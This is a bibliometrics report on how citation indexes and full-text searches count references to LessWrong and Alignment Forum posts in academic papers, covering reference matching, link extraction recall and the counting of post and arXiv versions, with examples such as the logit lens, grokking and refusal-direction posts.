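The logit lens is a fairly easy case, because the papers that list it in their bibliographies agree on its author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites the post *Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings* with its title, the year 2022 and a correct-looking address on alignmentforum.org, but lists the author as "Alignment Forum" instead of the person who wrote it.

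The same mistake appears in the bibliography's entry for a journal article, which lists the journal, *Frontiers in Human Dynamics*, as the author. Reference software may have entered the website's name in place of the author's.

This reference has no DOI, so OpenAlex has to match it by title, author and year. If OpenAlex has no record of the post, it drops the reference, and the wrong author makes no difference. If it has a record under the real author's name, the title and year match but the author doesn't, and whether OpenAlex links the reference to that record depends on how strict its matching is.

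In Semantic Scholar, the mistake affects one of the two fields that Kinney and colleagues mention. Software designed to parse personal names may compound the mistake by treating "Alignment Forum" as a person with the surname Forum. A match on the title alone might still succeed, because the title is long and unusual.

An index that creates records from references, such as Google Scholar, could end up with one record for the post under its real author and another under "Alignment Forum". Searching any index for works by "Alignment Forum" wouldn't help find the post's citations, because the results would mix posts by different people whose references also listed the forum as the author. The address in the reference still contains the post ID, so a search of the paper's text would identify the post correctly.

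### How many references get matched?

Studies of matching cover all kinds of references, and the results vary widely:

| Data | References | Linked to a record |
|---|---|---|
| S2ORC | 50 million | 26 million (52%) |
| unarXive | 40 million | 17 million (42%) |
| Journal articles in Semantic Scholar | 994 million | 897 million (90%) |

The first two rows come from *A Blocking-Based Approach to Enhance Large-Scale Reference Linking* (Saier, Luan and Färber, 2022), which collected figures for existing data sets. *S2ORC* (2019) introduced a large corpus of papers from Semantic Scholar, and unarXive is a collection of arXiv papers. S2ORC's software matched references by title alone, and its creators attributed the low figure to the many papers, mostly in physics, whose bibliographies omit titles. Machine learning papers normally include titles, so more of their references to other papers should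 match.

The last row is from Haupka, who studied about 37.5 million journal articles published from 2015 to 2023. The missing 10% includes references that publishers have withheld, so it doesn't measure only failed matching.

Haupka counted 983 million references in OpenAlex for the same articles, all of them linked to records. Semantic Scholar had fewer overall, at 897 million, but it had more linked references for about 9 million of the articles. It also had 14% more than OpenAlex for articles from the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher. Using both indexes would therefore find more citations than using either alone, at least for references to papers. The comparison leaves out conference papers and preprints, where much machine learning research appears.

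OpenAlex doesn't keep the references it fails to match, so a similar percentage can't be calculated from its own data. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) counts the references each database holds for 16.8 million publications found in all three. OpenAlex had 586 million, compared with 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus.

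OpenAlex had about 19% fewer references, mainly because the other two databases also keep references to works they don't index. When Culbert and colleagues counted only references to indexed works, the averages were similar. This is reassuring for most citation studies, but not for a study of forum posts, because OpenAlex leaves out the references that such a study needs. Culbert and colleagues also used a version of OpenAlex from August 2023, before the changes to its matching.

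An index can have a high overall match rate even if it fails to link any references to forum posts. If a set of papers contains a million references, 500 of them to forum posts, an index that linked all except those 500 would have a match rate of 99.95%.

### Matching references with each other

Saier and colleagues argue that software misses so many references partly because it compares them only with an existing collection of records. They propose comparing the references with each other instead. The software can then group two papers' references to the same work even if the work has no record, as counting forum citations requires.

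Their software splits each reference into seven fields and calculates how similar two references are in each field. The similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The software then averages the seven similarities, with a weight of 8 for the title, 6 for the author, 5 each for the journal and book title, 3 each for the year and volume, and 2 for the page numbers. Two references match if the average is at least 0.405.

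Applied to the two references to the logit lens post, this should work. If both papers write the title and the author in the same way, those fields each have a similarity of 1. Even if every other field counts as a complete mismatch, the score is

$$\frac{8 + 6}{8 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 2} = \frac{14}{32} \approx 0.44,$$

which is just above the threshold. The wrong year in one of the references doesn't prevent a match.

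It is less certain whether the software would match the "Alignment Forum" reference with a reference to the same post that names the real author. The two agree on the title and year but not the author. If fields that are empty in both references count as mismatches, the score is 11/32, or 0.34, and the software would treat them as different works. If the software ignores those fields, the score is 11/17, or 0.65, and the references match.

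Saier and colleagues tried the method on 300,000 references from arXiv papers, of which about 14,000 already had links to records. It added 2,442 links to records and grouped another 53,940 unlinked references with each other. They checked 500 comparisons by hand and found that 93% of the method's matches were correct and that it had found 79% of the true matches. Only 789 of the 9,917 papers in the test were in computer science, so the accuracy could differ for machine learning.

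### False matches

An index can also attach a citation to the wrong work. Bal (2026) asked on OpenAlex's user forum, in *Indexed articles are missing from the database*, why some cited works had no page in OpenAlex. To investigate, Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University compared one article's bibliography with its reference list in OpenAlex.

The article has 12 references. OpenAlex gave the number of cited works as 16 but displayed only 14, and Schubert found that just five of the 14 were correct. Of the other nine, seven were reviews of books that the article cites, one was an article with the same title as a cited book, and one was a whole book from which the article cites only a chapter. A magazine article in the bibliography was missing.

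Schubert suspected that the software strongly favors records with DOIs, which book reviews have more often than books do. If that's right, forum posts are at the same disadvantage as books. When a post has no record and a paper with a similar title has a DOI, the software may credit the post's citation to the paper instead. The paper shouldn't get that citation unless the two present the same work.

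The two works that OpenAlex counted but didn't display no longer had records. Schubert traced one of them to a change in July 2024, when OpenAlex merged 187,452 deleted Zenodo records into a single ID that had also been deleted. If a forum post has a DOI through Zenodo, it is safer to leave the copy in place, because deleting it could send the post's citations to a dead record.

These errors may be unusually common in the works Schubert examined. Bal had selected them because they cited missing records, and they came mostly from management and related fields, where authors cite many books. Still, of the 875 works Schubert could compare with both Crossref and Web of Science, only about 60 had the same number of references in OpenAlex as in either of the others. In another case, a 2010 article appeared to cite a work from 2016. Checking dates is a simple way to find such false matches, so any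 paper that is older than the forum post it appears to cite is worth checking.

### What a count of zero means

A search can find no citations because the post has no record, or because its record lists none. If the post has no record, the search can't find a citation, however many papers have cited the post. The correction for Google Scholar, $\hat{N} = nP/R$, can't estimate that number, because the number of results $n$ and the recall $R$ are both zero.

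A record with no citations is slightly better evidence, but only if matching works well for forum posts. Suppose five papers cite a post and the index has a 20% chance of linking each reference correctly. The chance that it misses all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If it had a 90% chance of linking each one, the chance of missing all five would be 1 in 100,000. These calculations treat the five references as independent, but if one error in the record causes them all to fail, a count of zero is more likely. Finding out which linking rate is closer to the truth requires testing the index on papers that are known to cite forum posts.

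| | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | References that it has matched to a record | Matched references, and apparently the text of some unmatched ones |
| Drops | References to works it doesn't hold, and those it fails to match | Citation links to works without a record; some references are also missing from the API |
| Can misassign | A post's citation to a similarly titled work, perhaps one with a DOI | A post's citation to a work with a similar title and author |
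| Why a post with zero citations may still be cited | It may have no record, or the references to it may lack a DOI and fail to match on other details | It may have no record, or the software may have misread the bibliographies or failed to match the title and author |

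## How can forum references be counted in the text of papers?

A full-text count searches the papers themselves, so it can find references to forum posts that no citation index records, as well as links in footnotes and running text. The main difficulty is extracting the links. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on arXiv papers. One widely used method found only 29% of the links, while a combination of two others that needs little computation found 88%.

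### The procedure

1. Choose the papers, for example every arXiv paper from 2025 with cs.LG as its primary category, and record how many there are.
2. Download each paper's PDF and, where it exists, the source in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most machine learning authors use.
3. Extract the links from the PDF's text, from its link layer (the list of addresses behind its clickable areas) and from the LaTeX source. Extract the bibliography entries too.
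4. Keep the links that lead to one of the forum hosts.
5. Reduce each of these links to its post ID.
6. Search the bibliography entries for the forums' names and for post titles, to catch references without a link. Look up each post on the forum to get its ID.
7. Remove repeats of the same ID within a paper, after noting whether each reference was in the bibliography or elsewhere.
8. Check a random sample of the results by hand.

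A single search pattern can do most of steps 4 and 5:

```
(?i)(?:lesswrong\.com|alignmentforum\.org|greaterwrong\.com|lesserwrong\.com)/posts/([a-z0-9]{17,24})
```

The first part, (?i), makes the search ignore case. The last part captures the post ID, including the longer IDs from the old Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The program should convert the IDs to lower case before comparing them. Other links to these hosts, such as those to a forum's front page or a user's profile, should go into a separate list for sorting by hand.

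### Getting the papers

arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* gives three ways to get full texts. Amazon's cloud storage has both PDFs and source files, the data-sharing site Kaggle has PDFs, and an export service allows programs to download a selection of papers. In March 2023 the whole collection came to 2.7 terabytes of PDFs and 2.9 terabytes of source files, and it was growing by around 100 gigabytes a month. Amazon charges the user for the transfer. It stores the papers in large monthly bundles, so someone who wants only machine learning papers has to download the other subjects too. For a sample of a few thousand papers, the export service is more practical.

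A LaTeX submission usually contains .tex files, which hold the text of the paper, and often a .bbl file, which holds the finished bibliography. Some authors also upload a .bib file, a database of references that can include works the paper doesn't cite. A search of .bib files should therefore keep only the entries that the paper cites. The source can also contain links in comments between authors, which don't appear in the PDF.

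### References without a link

Searching for links misses some references to forum posts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) cites a post by Neel Nanda and colleagues about how language models recall facts, but its entry prints the authors, year, title and "AI Alignment Forum" without a URL. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) prints the full URL for the same post, but its entry for the logit lens post has the title, the forum's name and a date, with no link.

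A reference that prints no web address may still have one in the link layer. The Association for Computational Linguistics template, which many papers about language models use, turns a reference's title into a clickable link if the author supplied an address. A search of the link layer would find forum links in these papers that a search of the visible text would miss.

If a reference includes no address, only a search for the forum's name or the post's title can find it. Searching bibliography entries for "LessWrong", "Less Wrong" and "Alignment Forum" would find both entries above and the one in which Roytburg and Miller list "Alignment Forum" as the author. Restricting this search to bibliographies avoids most ordinary uses of the phrase "less wrong".

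Some entries name neither the forum nor its address, such as those that give only a title and a shortened link. Following the shortened link is the surest way to identify the post, if it still works. Otherwise, one can compare the entry's title with a list of forum post titles. *S2ORC* describes a way to compare titles that tolerates small differences. It breaks each title into overlapping strings of three characters and calculates two numbers. $J$ is the number of strings that the titles share, divided by the number of distinct strings across both. $C$ is the number they share, divided by the number in the shorter title. The similarity is

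$$S = \frac{2JC}{J + C},$$

and two titles match if it is above 0.8.

The entry for the Nanda post in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds "(Post 1)" to the title, because the post is the first of a series. The two versions of the title still match closely. Without spaces and punctuation, they share 61 of 66 strings, so $J$ is 0.92, $C$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.96.

The entry for the logit lens is harder to match because it adds the forum's name to the end of the title, giving "Interpreting gpt: The logit lens ai alignment forum". If the software treats all of this as the title, it shares 25 strings out of 41 with the real one. $J$ is then 0.61 and $S$ is 0.76, which is too low for a match. Deleting the forums' names from the entries before comparing titles fixes this.

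A title match should have other support, such as the name of the post's author or a mention of the forum, because a paper may have the same title as a post.

### How many links the software finds

Obadage and colleagues tested link extraction on 200 arXiv papers, half from 1992 to 2015 and half from 2016 to 2024. Two people read 100 PDFs each and listed every link, including those in the link layer. A second person rechecked half the papers, and the two agreed on 99.2% of the links. The final list had 2,338 distinct links.

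The researchers then ran software on several versions of each paper and compared its output with the list. They required a strict match, so a link missing its last few characters counted as wrong. The table shows recall out of the 2,338 links.

| What the software searched | Correct links | Recall (95% interval) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PDF text | 558 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| PDF text and link layer | 1,887 | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.60 |
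| LaTeX source | 1,174 | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) | 0.74 |
| GROBID XML | 670 | 0.29 (0.22–0.38) | 0.69 |
| PDF text, link layer and LaTeX source | 2,059 | 0.88 (0.84–0.91) | 0.57 |

GROBID is a free program that converts a PDF into XML, a text format with labels for the title, sections, references and other parts.

A plain-text search may do even worse on typical papers, because the test favoured papers in which such a search works. Obadage and colleagues chose the test papers by searching the plain text of a larger sample and keeping those with more links than a set threshold.

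The combination in the last row takes little computing. Extracting links from the text and link layers of about 468,000 PDFs took 26 hours of processor time, and extracting them from the LaTeX source of 435,000 papers took 135 hours. Replacing the LaTeX source with the PDF converted to Markdown, a simple formatting language, raised recall slightly, to 0.90, but converting 440,000 papers took about 8,000 hours on graphics processors.

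Asking a language model to list the links worked less well. Given the text and link layer, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, found 38% of the links, and 47% of the addresses it returned weren't in the PDF. Stronger models would probably do better, but forum addresses are regular enough for a search pattern to find.

### Why the results differ so much

Many links in the test had an address that readers can't see on the page. The words "arXiv: 1605.01082" in a bibliography, for example, can lead to a paper's page when clicked. Obadage and colleagues put 1,295 of the 2,338 links, or 55%, in this category. The table shows the share of links that each method missed in three overlapping groups:

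| Group | Text and link layer | LaTeX source | GROBID XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden links (1,295) | 13% | 67% | 98% |
| Links in bibliographies (1,781) | 14% | 46% | 67% |
| Links in footnotes (275) | 42% | 40% | 91% |

Searching LaTeX source misses hidden links because authors often use macros, which are commands that expand into longer text. The source may contain only a paper's arXiv number and a macro that builds the address from it, so the full address isn't in the file.

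GROBID did poorly partly because the researchers tested an old version (0.8.1, from September 2024) and took links from only one kind of label in the XML. Searching the whole file, including the text of the references, might find more links.

Newer versions of GROBID should also do better. lfoppiano (2025), in *Extract URLs from annotations in any part of the fulltext*, proposed a change to how GROBID handles links behind ordinary words. In the example, a paper says that its data are available under the clickable name DATAmic13, which GROBID's existing rules didn't recognise as a link because it doesn't look like an address. The developers adopted the change in January 2026, and GROBID (2026) lists it among the additions in version 0.9.0, released that April. Measuring how much it raises recall will require a new test.

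Precision is low in all five rows partly because of the strict match. If a link runs over two lines, the software may return only the first half, which counts as a wrong answer even if the link layer also supplies the complete address. In a forum count, this fragment would usually do no harm, because it gives the same post ID as the complete address. Most other wrong answers disappear too, because the search keeps only addresses on the forum hosts. The precision of a forum search should therefore be close to 1, although the hand check still has to confirm this. The main errors left would be links that aren't citations, such as a link to the source of a data set of forum posts.

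### S2ORC and other ready-made collections

Semantic Scholar's full-text collection, S2ORC, would save the work of downloading and converting papers. According to *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026), the release of 26 May 2026 had 15,679,781 papers, each with a subject label. These labels would help pick out computer science papers.

But Semantic Scholar uses GROBID to produce S2ORC, so searching S2ORC for forum links could miss most of them. The 29% from the test is only a rough guide, because Semantic Scholar may use a different version of GROBID and also processes LaTeX source where available. The original S2ORC used version 0.5.5, which is much older than the version in the test. The Allen Institute for AI describes the current S2ORC as a reimplementation that can differ in its details.

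S2ORC is better suited to the search by name and title. The original version split each bibliography entry into title, authors, year and venue, with no separate field for a web address. GROBID splits entries fairly accurately. An earlier comparison of ten programs for parsing bibliographies ranked it first, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89, and S2ORC's creators got a similar result on 200 of their own papers. The original collection also included bibliographies from papers whose full text couldn't be shared, so it had 27.6 million bibliographies but only 8.1 million full texts parsed from PDFs.

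The Allen Institute for AI continuously rebuilds the current collection, so a study should stick to a single release, as with OpenAlex.

OpenAlex has a larger collection. Its *Fulltext* describes more than 50 million PDFs and about 43 million XML files generated by GROBID. Users can select papers by topic and year and download them with a free key, up to a daily limit. The PDFs are more useful here than the XML because they retain their embedded links.

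The XML files also come from different versions of GROBID, which arrange the text differently. A program written for one version's files can return nothing from another's without warning. If the older format is more common among older papers, citations could appear to grow when only the file format has changed. OpenAlex warns of missing and duplicated references. Papers that exist only as scanned images have little or no usable text.

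Two other collections contain only arXiv papers:

- unarXive 2022, by Saier, Krause and Färber (2023), has structured full texts of 1.9 million papers over 32 years, with a citation network. It is large enough to include most machine learning papers on arXiv up to 2022, but it can't show what has happened since.
- The collection that Obadage and colleagues released has about 360,000 papers from 1992 to 2024 in several formats, along with the links they extracted from each format. Searching these lists for the forum hosts would be the quickest way to get a first count. The papers come from a snapshot of arXiv taken in January 2024, so the last year is probably incomplete. The collection is also a sample of all subjects, and it excludes papers that failed to convert to any of the formats.

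Downloading the PDFs and source files from arXiv is better for a count that runs to the present. The ready-made collections are useful for testing the procedure first.

### Do the test results apply to forum links?

The test covered all kinds of links, but authors often print forum addresses in full, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* does for the Nanda post. A plain-text search should therefore find more than 24% of forum links. It found 558 links in the test. Even if none of those were hidden, that is only 54% of the 1,043 links outside the hidden category.

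Line breaks explain some of the remaining misses. About 18% of the links in the test ran over more than one line. The strict match counts a link cut off at the end of a line as a miss, but the link can still be usable for a forum count. For example, the address of the Nanda post is 113 characters long. The domain ends at character 30, the post ID takes up characters 38 to 54, and the last 59 characters are a slash and words from the title. If the line breaks anywhere after the ID, the search pattern above still finds the post.

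If a URL breaks across lines inside the post ID or just before it, the first line still contains the domain, so the software can join the next line to it and search again. In a paper with two columns or numbered lines, the next piece of extracted text may not be the rest of the URL. In that case, the title in the same bibliography entry can identify the post.

Searching LaTeX source should also find a larger share of forum links than its recall of 0.50 suggests. A macro can build an address from an arXiv number or a DOI, but a forum post normally has neither, so the author has to supply the address, which should then be in one of the source files. A search limited to .tex and .bbl files could still miss it if the bibliography style leaves out web addresses or the author uploaded only a .bib file.

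Other features of forum links lower recall. The ACL template hides their addresses from a plain-text search. Links in footnotes, which only a full-text search can find, are harder to extract than links in bibliographies, so a count may miss more of them. Some authors also leave out the "https://" in an address. In the test, searching the text and link layer found 70% of these shortened links, and GROBID's XML contained almost none.

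Recall also varied a lot between websites. Searching the text and link layer found 99% of links to arxiv.org but none of the links to aws.amazon.com, Amazon's cloud computing site. Average recall across all websites is a poor estimate of recall for any one of them. The sample is another reason for caution, because 105 of the 200 papers were in physics and only 65 in computer science.

An earlier pilot shows that recall depends heavily on the choice of papers. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust URL Extraction for Open Science*, tested 87 links from 10 papers. Recall was higher for GROBID's XML (0.45) than for LaTeX source (0.28). The later test, which used the same version of GROBID, found the reverse, with 0.29 for GROBID's XML and 0.50 for LaTeX source.

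Anyone counting forum references should therefore measure recall on forum references, using papers that the search didn't select. One could choose papers at random from a subject where forum references are common, such as interpretability, then read their bibliographies and footnotes and click on the cited titles to reveal hidden links. Running the full procedure on the same papers shows what share of these references it finds.

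If the readers find 100 forum references and the procedure finds 85 of them, its recall is 0.85, give or take about 0.07. The uncertainty is larger if several references come from the same paper, because the procedure tends to find or miss them together. Obadage and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole papers. They drew 200 papers at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated recall. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval in the table covers the middle 95% of the results.

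### Correcting the count

The correction is the same as for a Google Scholar search: the estimated true count is the found count times precision, divided by recall.

Suppose a search finds 300 forum links and a hand check shows that nearly all are correct. If recall is 0.29, as in the test of GROBID's XML, the estimate is 300 / 0.29, or about 1,030 links. If recall is 0.81, as for the text and link layer, the estimate is about 370. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.8.

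Low recall also makes the estimate less certain. Given the intervals from the test, the first estimate could range from about 790 to 1,360, and the second from about 350 to 400. A method that finds most of the links is better than one that needs a large correction.

A count of forum references should be corrected using the search's recall for all forum references, including those that only a name or title search could find. Recall for links corrects only for missed links. Suppose papers contain 100 forum references, 20 of them without a link. If a search finds 70 of the 80 links, its recall for links is 0.875, and dividing 70 by 0.875 gives 80 references instead of 100.

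Recall can also change over time, so a study of growth should measure it separately for early and late papers. In papers from 2015, Obadage and colleagues extracted about 66% as many links from HTML versions as from the text and link layer. In papers from 2022, the figure was about 93%, possibly because the software that converts LaTeX to HTML had improved. If extraction from the text and link layer was equally complete in both years, a count from HTML alone would exaggerate growth by about 40%.

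The share of papers that cite the forums needs its own recall figure, because finding any one of a paper's forum references is enough to count the paper. If a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each reference, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one of the four in the paper by Belrose and colleagues, but a 50% chance for a paper with only one. Dividing the number of citing papers found by the recall for references would therefore overestimate how many papers cite the forums.

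## How should citations be counted when a post also exists as an arXiv paper?

When a forum post also exists as an arXiv paper, a study should list the papers that cite each version, then count the papers that appear on either list. Citation indexes often can't supply both lists, because an index may credit the post's citations to the arXiv paper, keep them under a separate record or leave them out. Which of these happens depends largely on how similar the two titles are.

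### Which posts and papers are versions of the same work?

A version pair is a forum post and an arXiv or conference paper that present the same work. A post can stand in four relations to a paper, and only two of them make a version pair:

| Relation | Example | Version pair? |
|---|---|---|
| The same text is in both places | A post that its author uploads to arXiv unchanged | Yes |
| The authors later expand the post into a paper | The grokking and refusal posts described below | Yes |
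| The post only announces a paper | An abstract with a link | No |
| The post has no paper | The logit lens post | No |

The logit lens post has no paper version, so authors who want to credit the original can cite only the post. Belrose and colleagues later wrote a paper that improves the method, but that paper is new work rather than another version of the post.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) studies small models that first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learn to handle new ones, a change called grokking. The post came out on 15 August 2022. The work appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), with five authors instead of two. A note on the post describes the paper as a "significantly updated version"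 of the work.

In the other case, the post and the paper have almost the same title. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published the post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April as a preview of a paper. The post reported that a single direction in a chat model's internal activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. On 18 June they added a note that the paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, was on arXiv, and Arditi and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year.

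A post that only announces a paper is not a version of it, because readers have to open the paper to learn what the authors did. A reference to the announcement still counts as a citation of a forum post, even though the citing authors probably had the paper in mind. For posts that fall between an announcement and an early version, a workable test is whether the post itself explains the method and reports the results. The refusal post passes this test, although its authors called it a preview.

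### Three counts for one work

Suppose 60 papers cite a post, 200 cite the arXiv paper, and 25 of these papers cite both. There are three ways to count them:

| What to count | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite the post | 60 | How often do papers cite the forum version? |
| Papers that cite the arXiv paper | 200 | How often do papers cite the formal version? |
| Distinct papers that cite either | 235 | How many papers cite the work in any form? |

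The formula for the last row is

$$\text{either} = \text{post} + \text{paper} - \text{both} = 60 + 200 - 25 = 235.$$

Adding the first two rows gives 260, which is about 11% too high because it double-counts the 25 papers that cite both versions. Only 35 of the 60 papers in the first row cite the post without also citing the arXiv paper.

Google Scholar's help page for author profiles gives a smaller example. An author merges a version that has 27 citations with one that has 4, and the total comes to 30 instead of 31, probably because one paper cites both versions.

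The right figure for measuring how often papers cite the forums is 60, the number of papers that cite the post. The figure of 235 includes another 175 papers that cite only the arXiv version, so using it would count arXiv citations as forum citations. However, 235 is the better measure of how widely other researchers have taken up the work. A study can report both, as long as only the post count goes into the total number of forum references and the share of papers that cite the forums.

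If the overlap is unknown, the number of distinct citing papers is at least the larger of the two counts and at most their sum, so here it is between 200 and 260. Narrowing the range requires comparing the two lists of citing papers.

Once the lists are available, combining them and deleting the duplicates is easier than using the formula, especially if a work has more than two versions. The grokking work, for example, also exists as an online notebook, which the post links to. The refusal paper has arXiv and NeurIPS versions, and a reference to either is a citation of the paper.

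Citing papers also need to be deduplicated. A citing paper that is both on arXiv and in a conference's proceedings may be listed twice, and subtracting the papers that cite both versions of the cited work doesn't remove that duplicate.

### How titles change the numbers

An index can do three things with the 60 references to the post. If it handles everything else correctly, it will show these counts:

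| What the index does with the references | Count for the post | Count for the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them under a separate record | 60 | 200 |
| Credits them to the paper | None | 235 |
| Drops them | None | 200 |

When an index treats the references as citations of the paper, the post no longer appears in the total. The 235 is then a correct count of papers citing the work, but readers can't recover the 60 from it.

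This is the main risk for the refusal post, because it has the same first author as the paper and its title differs only in using "LLMs" instead of "Language Models". Software that tolerates small differences could easily mistake a reference to the post for a reference to the paper. The grokking titles have only three words in common, so an index is more likely to store references to the grokking post separately if the post has a record, or lose them if it doesn't.

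How similar the titles must be depends on the index's rules. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, matched preprints to journal articles using the Dice similarity of their titles. This is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both titles. They accepted a match if it was above 0.3 and the first author was the same. The grokking titles have six and seven words and share three, so their similarity is 6/13, or 0.46. S2ORC's rule, which compares strings of three characters and requires a score above 0.8, is much stricter:

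| Rule | Grokking titles | Refusal titles |
|---|---|---|
| Miura and Sakata (above 0.3, same first author) | 0.46, match | 0.84, match |
| S2ORC (above 0.8) | 0.58, no match | 0.76, no match |

The looser rule joins both pairs and the stricter one joins neither, even though the refusal titles look almost identical. An index with a threshold between the two would join only the refusal pair.

Strict matching rules miss many versions of the same work. In *arXiv e-prints and the journal of record*, Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) matched 474,011 of 744,583 arXiv papers to journal articles. They didn't treat two documents as the same if the title, authors or abstract had changed significantly, and they warn that this underestimates how much of arXiv's content reaches journals. Their rule would miss a match like the grokking pair, which has a new title and three more authors.

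Miura and Sakata used their looser rule to find 556,639 links between preprints and journal articles that preprint servers did not already have. The added links raised the share of arXiv papers with a known journal version from 46.5% to about 70%.

A forum study could use the same rule to find possible version pairs and then check each one by hand, because researchers often write several pieces on one subject, and different works can have similar titles. Notes like those on the grokking and refusal posts usually show whether a post and a paper are the same work.

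The requirement for the same first author is also hard to apply on the forums, where many people use pseudonyms. The refusal post lists two of its five authors as "Aaquib111" and "wesg", while the paper gives their names as Aaquib Syed and Wes Gurnee. The rule still works here because the first author, Andy Arditi, used a real name in both.

### Semantic Scholar's duplicate-merging model

Semantic Scholar can combine a post with its paper in two ways. If the post has no record, its software may match a reference to the post with the paper's record. If the post has its own record, a separate model called S2APLER may classify that record as a duplicate of the paper's.

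According to Kinney and colleagues, S2APLER first sorts records into blocks of similar titles, so it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. A trained model then scores each pair within a block on the similarity of their titles, abstracts, authors, venues and other details.

The refusal post and paper would probably be placed in the same block. The model would then weigh their nearly identical titles against the usernames, the two extra authors and the different venues. The grokking titles may be too different to share a block. If so, the model never compares the two records, however much their authors and contents overlap. Kinney and colleagues recognise that authors sometimes release a new version under an almost completely different title, but a method that starts from titles has trouble with these cases.

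The training data may not suit forum posts either. Kinney and colleagues built it from records whose sources supplied a PDF or a DOI, and a typical forum post has neither. They labeled two records as duplicates if they had the same PDF or DOI, and as different papers if they had similar titles but different PDFs or DOIs. A preprint and its published version can also have different DOIs, so some pairs labeled as different papers may be versions of the same work.

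### Merging in Google Scholar

When Google Scholar groups the versions of a work, it makes the publisher's full text the primary version if it has that text. For the refusal work, this would favour the NeurIPS proceedings copy, and the forum post could be grouped under it. A reader can check this by looking for a forum address in the list of versions under the paper's entry. Even if the post isn't listed, the entry's citations may include references to the post that Scholar matched to the paper.

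Google Scholar sometimes groups works that differ considerably. Dotson (2020), in *Google Scholar Versions*, examined theses and dissertations with unusually high citation counts. Scholar had merged nearly half of the highly cited ones with documents in other formats, often much shorter journal articles, some of which had additional authors. Scholar could also merge a forum post with the longer paper that grew out of it, so a post's high citation count may actually come from citations to the paper.

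Authors can also merge versions themselves by selecting two entries on their Google Scholar profile, clicking "Merge" and choosing which description to keep. This could join the grokking post and paper despite their different titles. Google Scholar describes merging as a change to the profile, so the two may still appear separately in an ordinary search. A study should therefore state whether its citation counts come from profiles or search results.

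On a Scholar profile, an asterisk next to a citation count means that the count includes citations that may not belong to the article. A crossed-out count means that Scholar has classified the article as a duplicate of another one on the profile. Scholar shows the same citations next to both articles but includes them only once in the author's total, so adding up the displayed counts includes them twice.

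### Versions in OpenAlex

OpenAlex groups copies of a document, which it calls locations, into works. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex assigns a copy to an existing work if they share a DOI, PubMed ID or arXiv ID. Otherwise it compares simplified titles and author names. A copy that matches no existing work becomes a new one.

A post that exists only on a forum usually won't reach this step, because OpenAlex's sources don't normally include it. OpenAlex can still count a reference to the post as a citation of the paper if it matches the reference to the paper by title and author. If the author has put a copy of the post on Zenodo, OpenAlex may also merge that copy with the paper. This is more likely for the refusal post than for the grokking post, because the refusal post's title is closer to its paper's title.

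Anyone can check for such a merge by requesting every location of the paper, as OpenAlex's *Locations* explains. The list shows each copy's title and address, and whether it is a submitted, accepted or published version. It doesn't show which copy a citing paper referred to, because OpenAlex records citations between works, not between copies. OpenAlex therefore can't separate a post's citations from a paper's once the two are merged into one work.

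Merges can also change the result of a repeated count. OpenAlex's *Data reference* explains that when two records turn out to be one paper, the ID of one permanently redirects to the other. Suppose a study saves the ID of a post's record and looks it up again a year later. If OpenAlex has since merged the post's record with the arXiv paper's, the count could rise from 60 to 235 with no new citations. Comparing the returned ID with the requested one reveals the merge.

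### Sorting the references in the text of papers

A full-text count avoids these problems because it uses each reference as written in the citing paper. A reference with a forum address counts toward the post, and one with an arXiv number or a link to the conference paper counts toward the paper. This works equally well for the grokking and refusal pairs.

References without a link are harder to sort. In a citing paper's text, both versions of the refusal work would normally appear as "Arditi et al., 2024", so they can be told apart only in the bibliography. Two clues there are whether the title uses "LLMs" or "Language Models" and whether the entry lists five or seven authors. The grokking versions are easier to tell apart because both their titles and their years differ.

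Some entries may combine details of both versions, such as the post's title with an arXiv number. It is reasonable to classify these by their link, since readers would follow it, and to also tally them separately. If there are many, the study can report the post count with and without them.

### Citations before and after the paper appears

Once a paper exists, some authors who would have cited the post will cite the paper instead. Here the invented case is spread over three years, with the paper appearing at the start of the second:

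| Year | Cite the post | Cite the paper | Cite both | Cite either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 12 | 78 |
| 3 | 15 | 130 | 13 | 132 |

The number of papers that cite the work in either form rises from 25 to 132 a year, while citations of the post fall from 25 to 15. Someone who counted only citations of the post could wrongly conclude that interest was fading.

Citations shift in a similar way when a journal publishes a preprint. Miura and Sakata describe earlier research in which preprints drew citations in the first few months after posting and fewer after journal publication. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) also notes that most citations after publication go to the published version, although some papers still cite the preprint. These studies compare preprints with journal articles, so the shift from a forum post to an arXiv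 paper could be larger or smaller.

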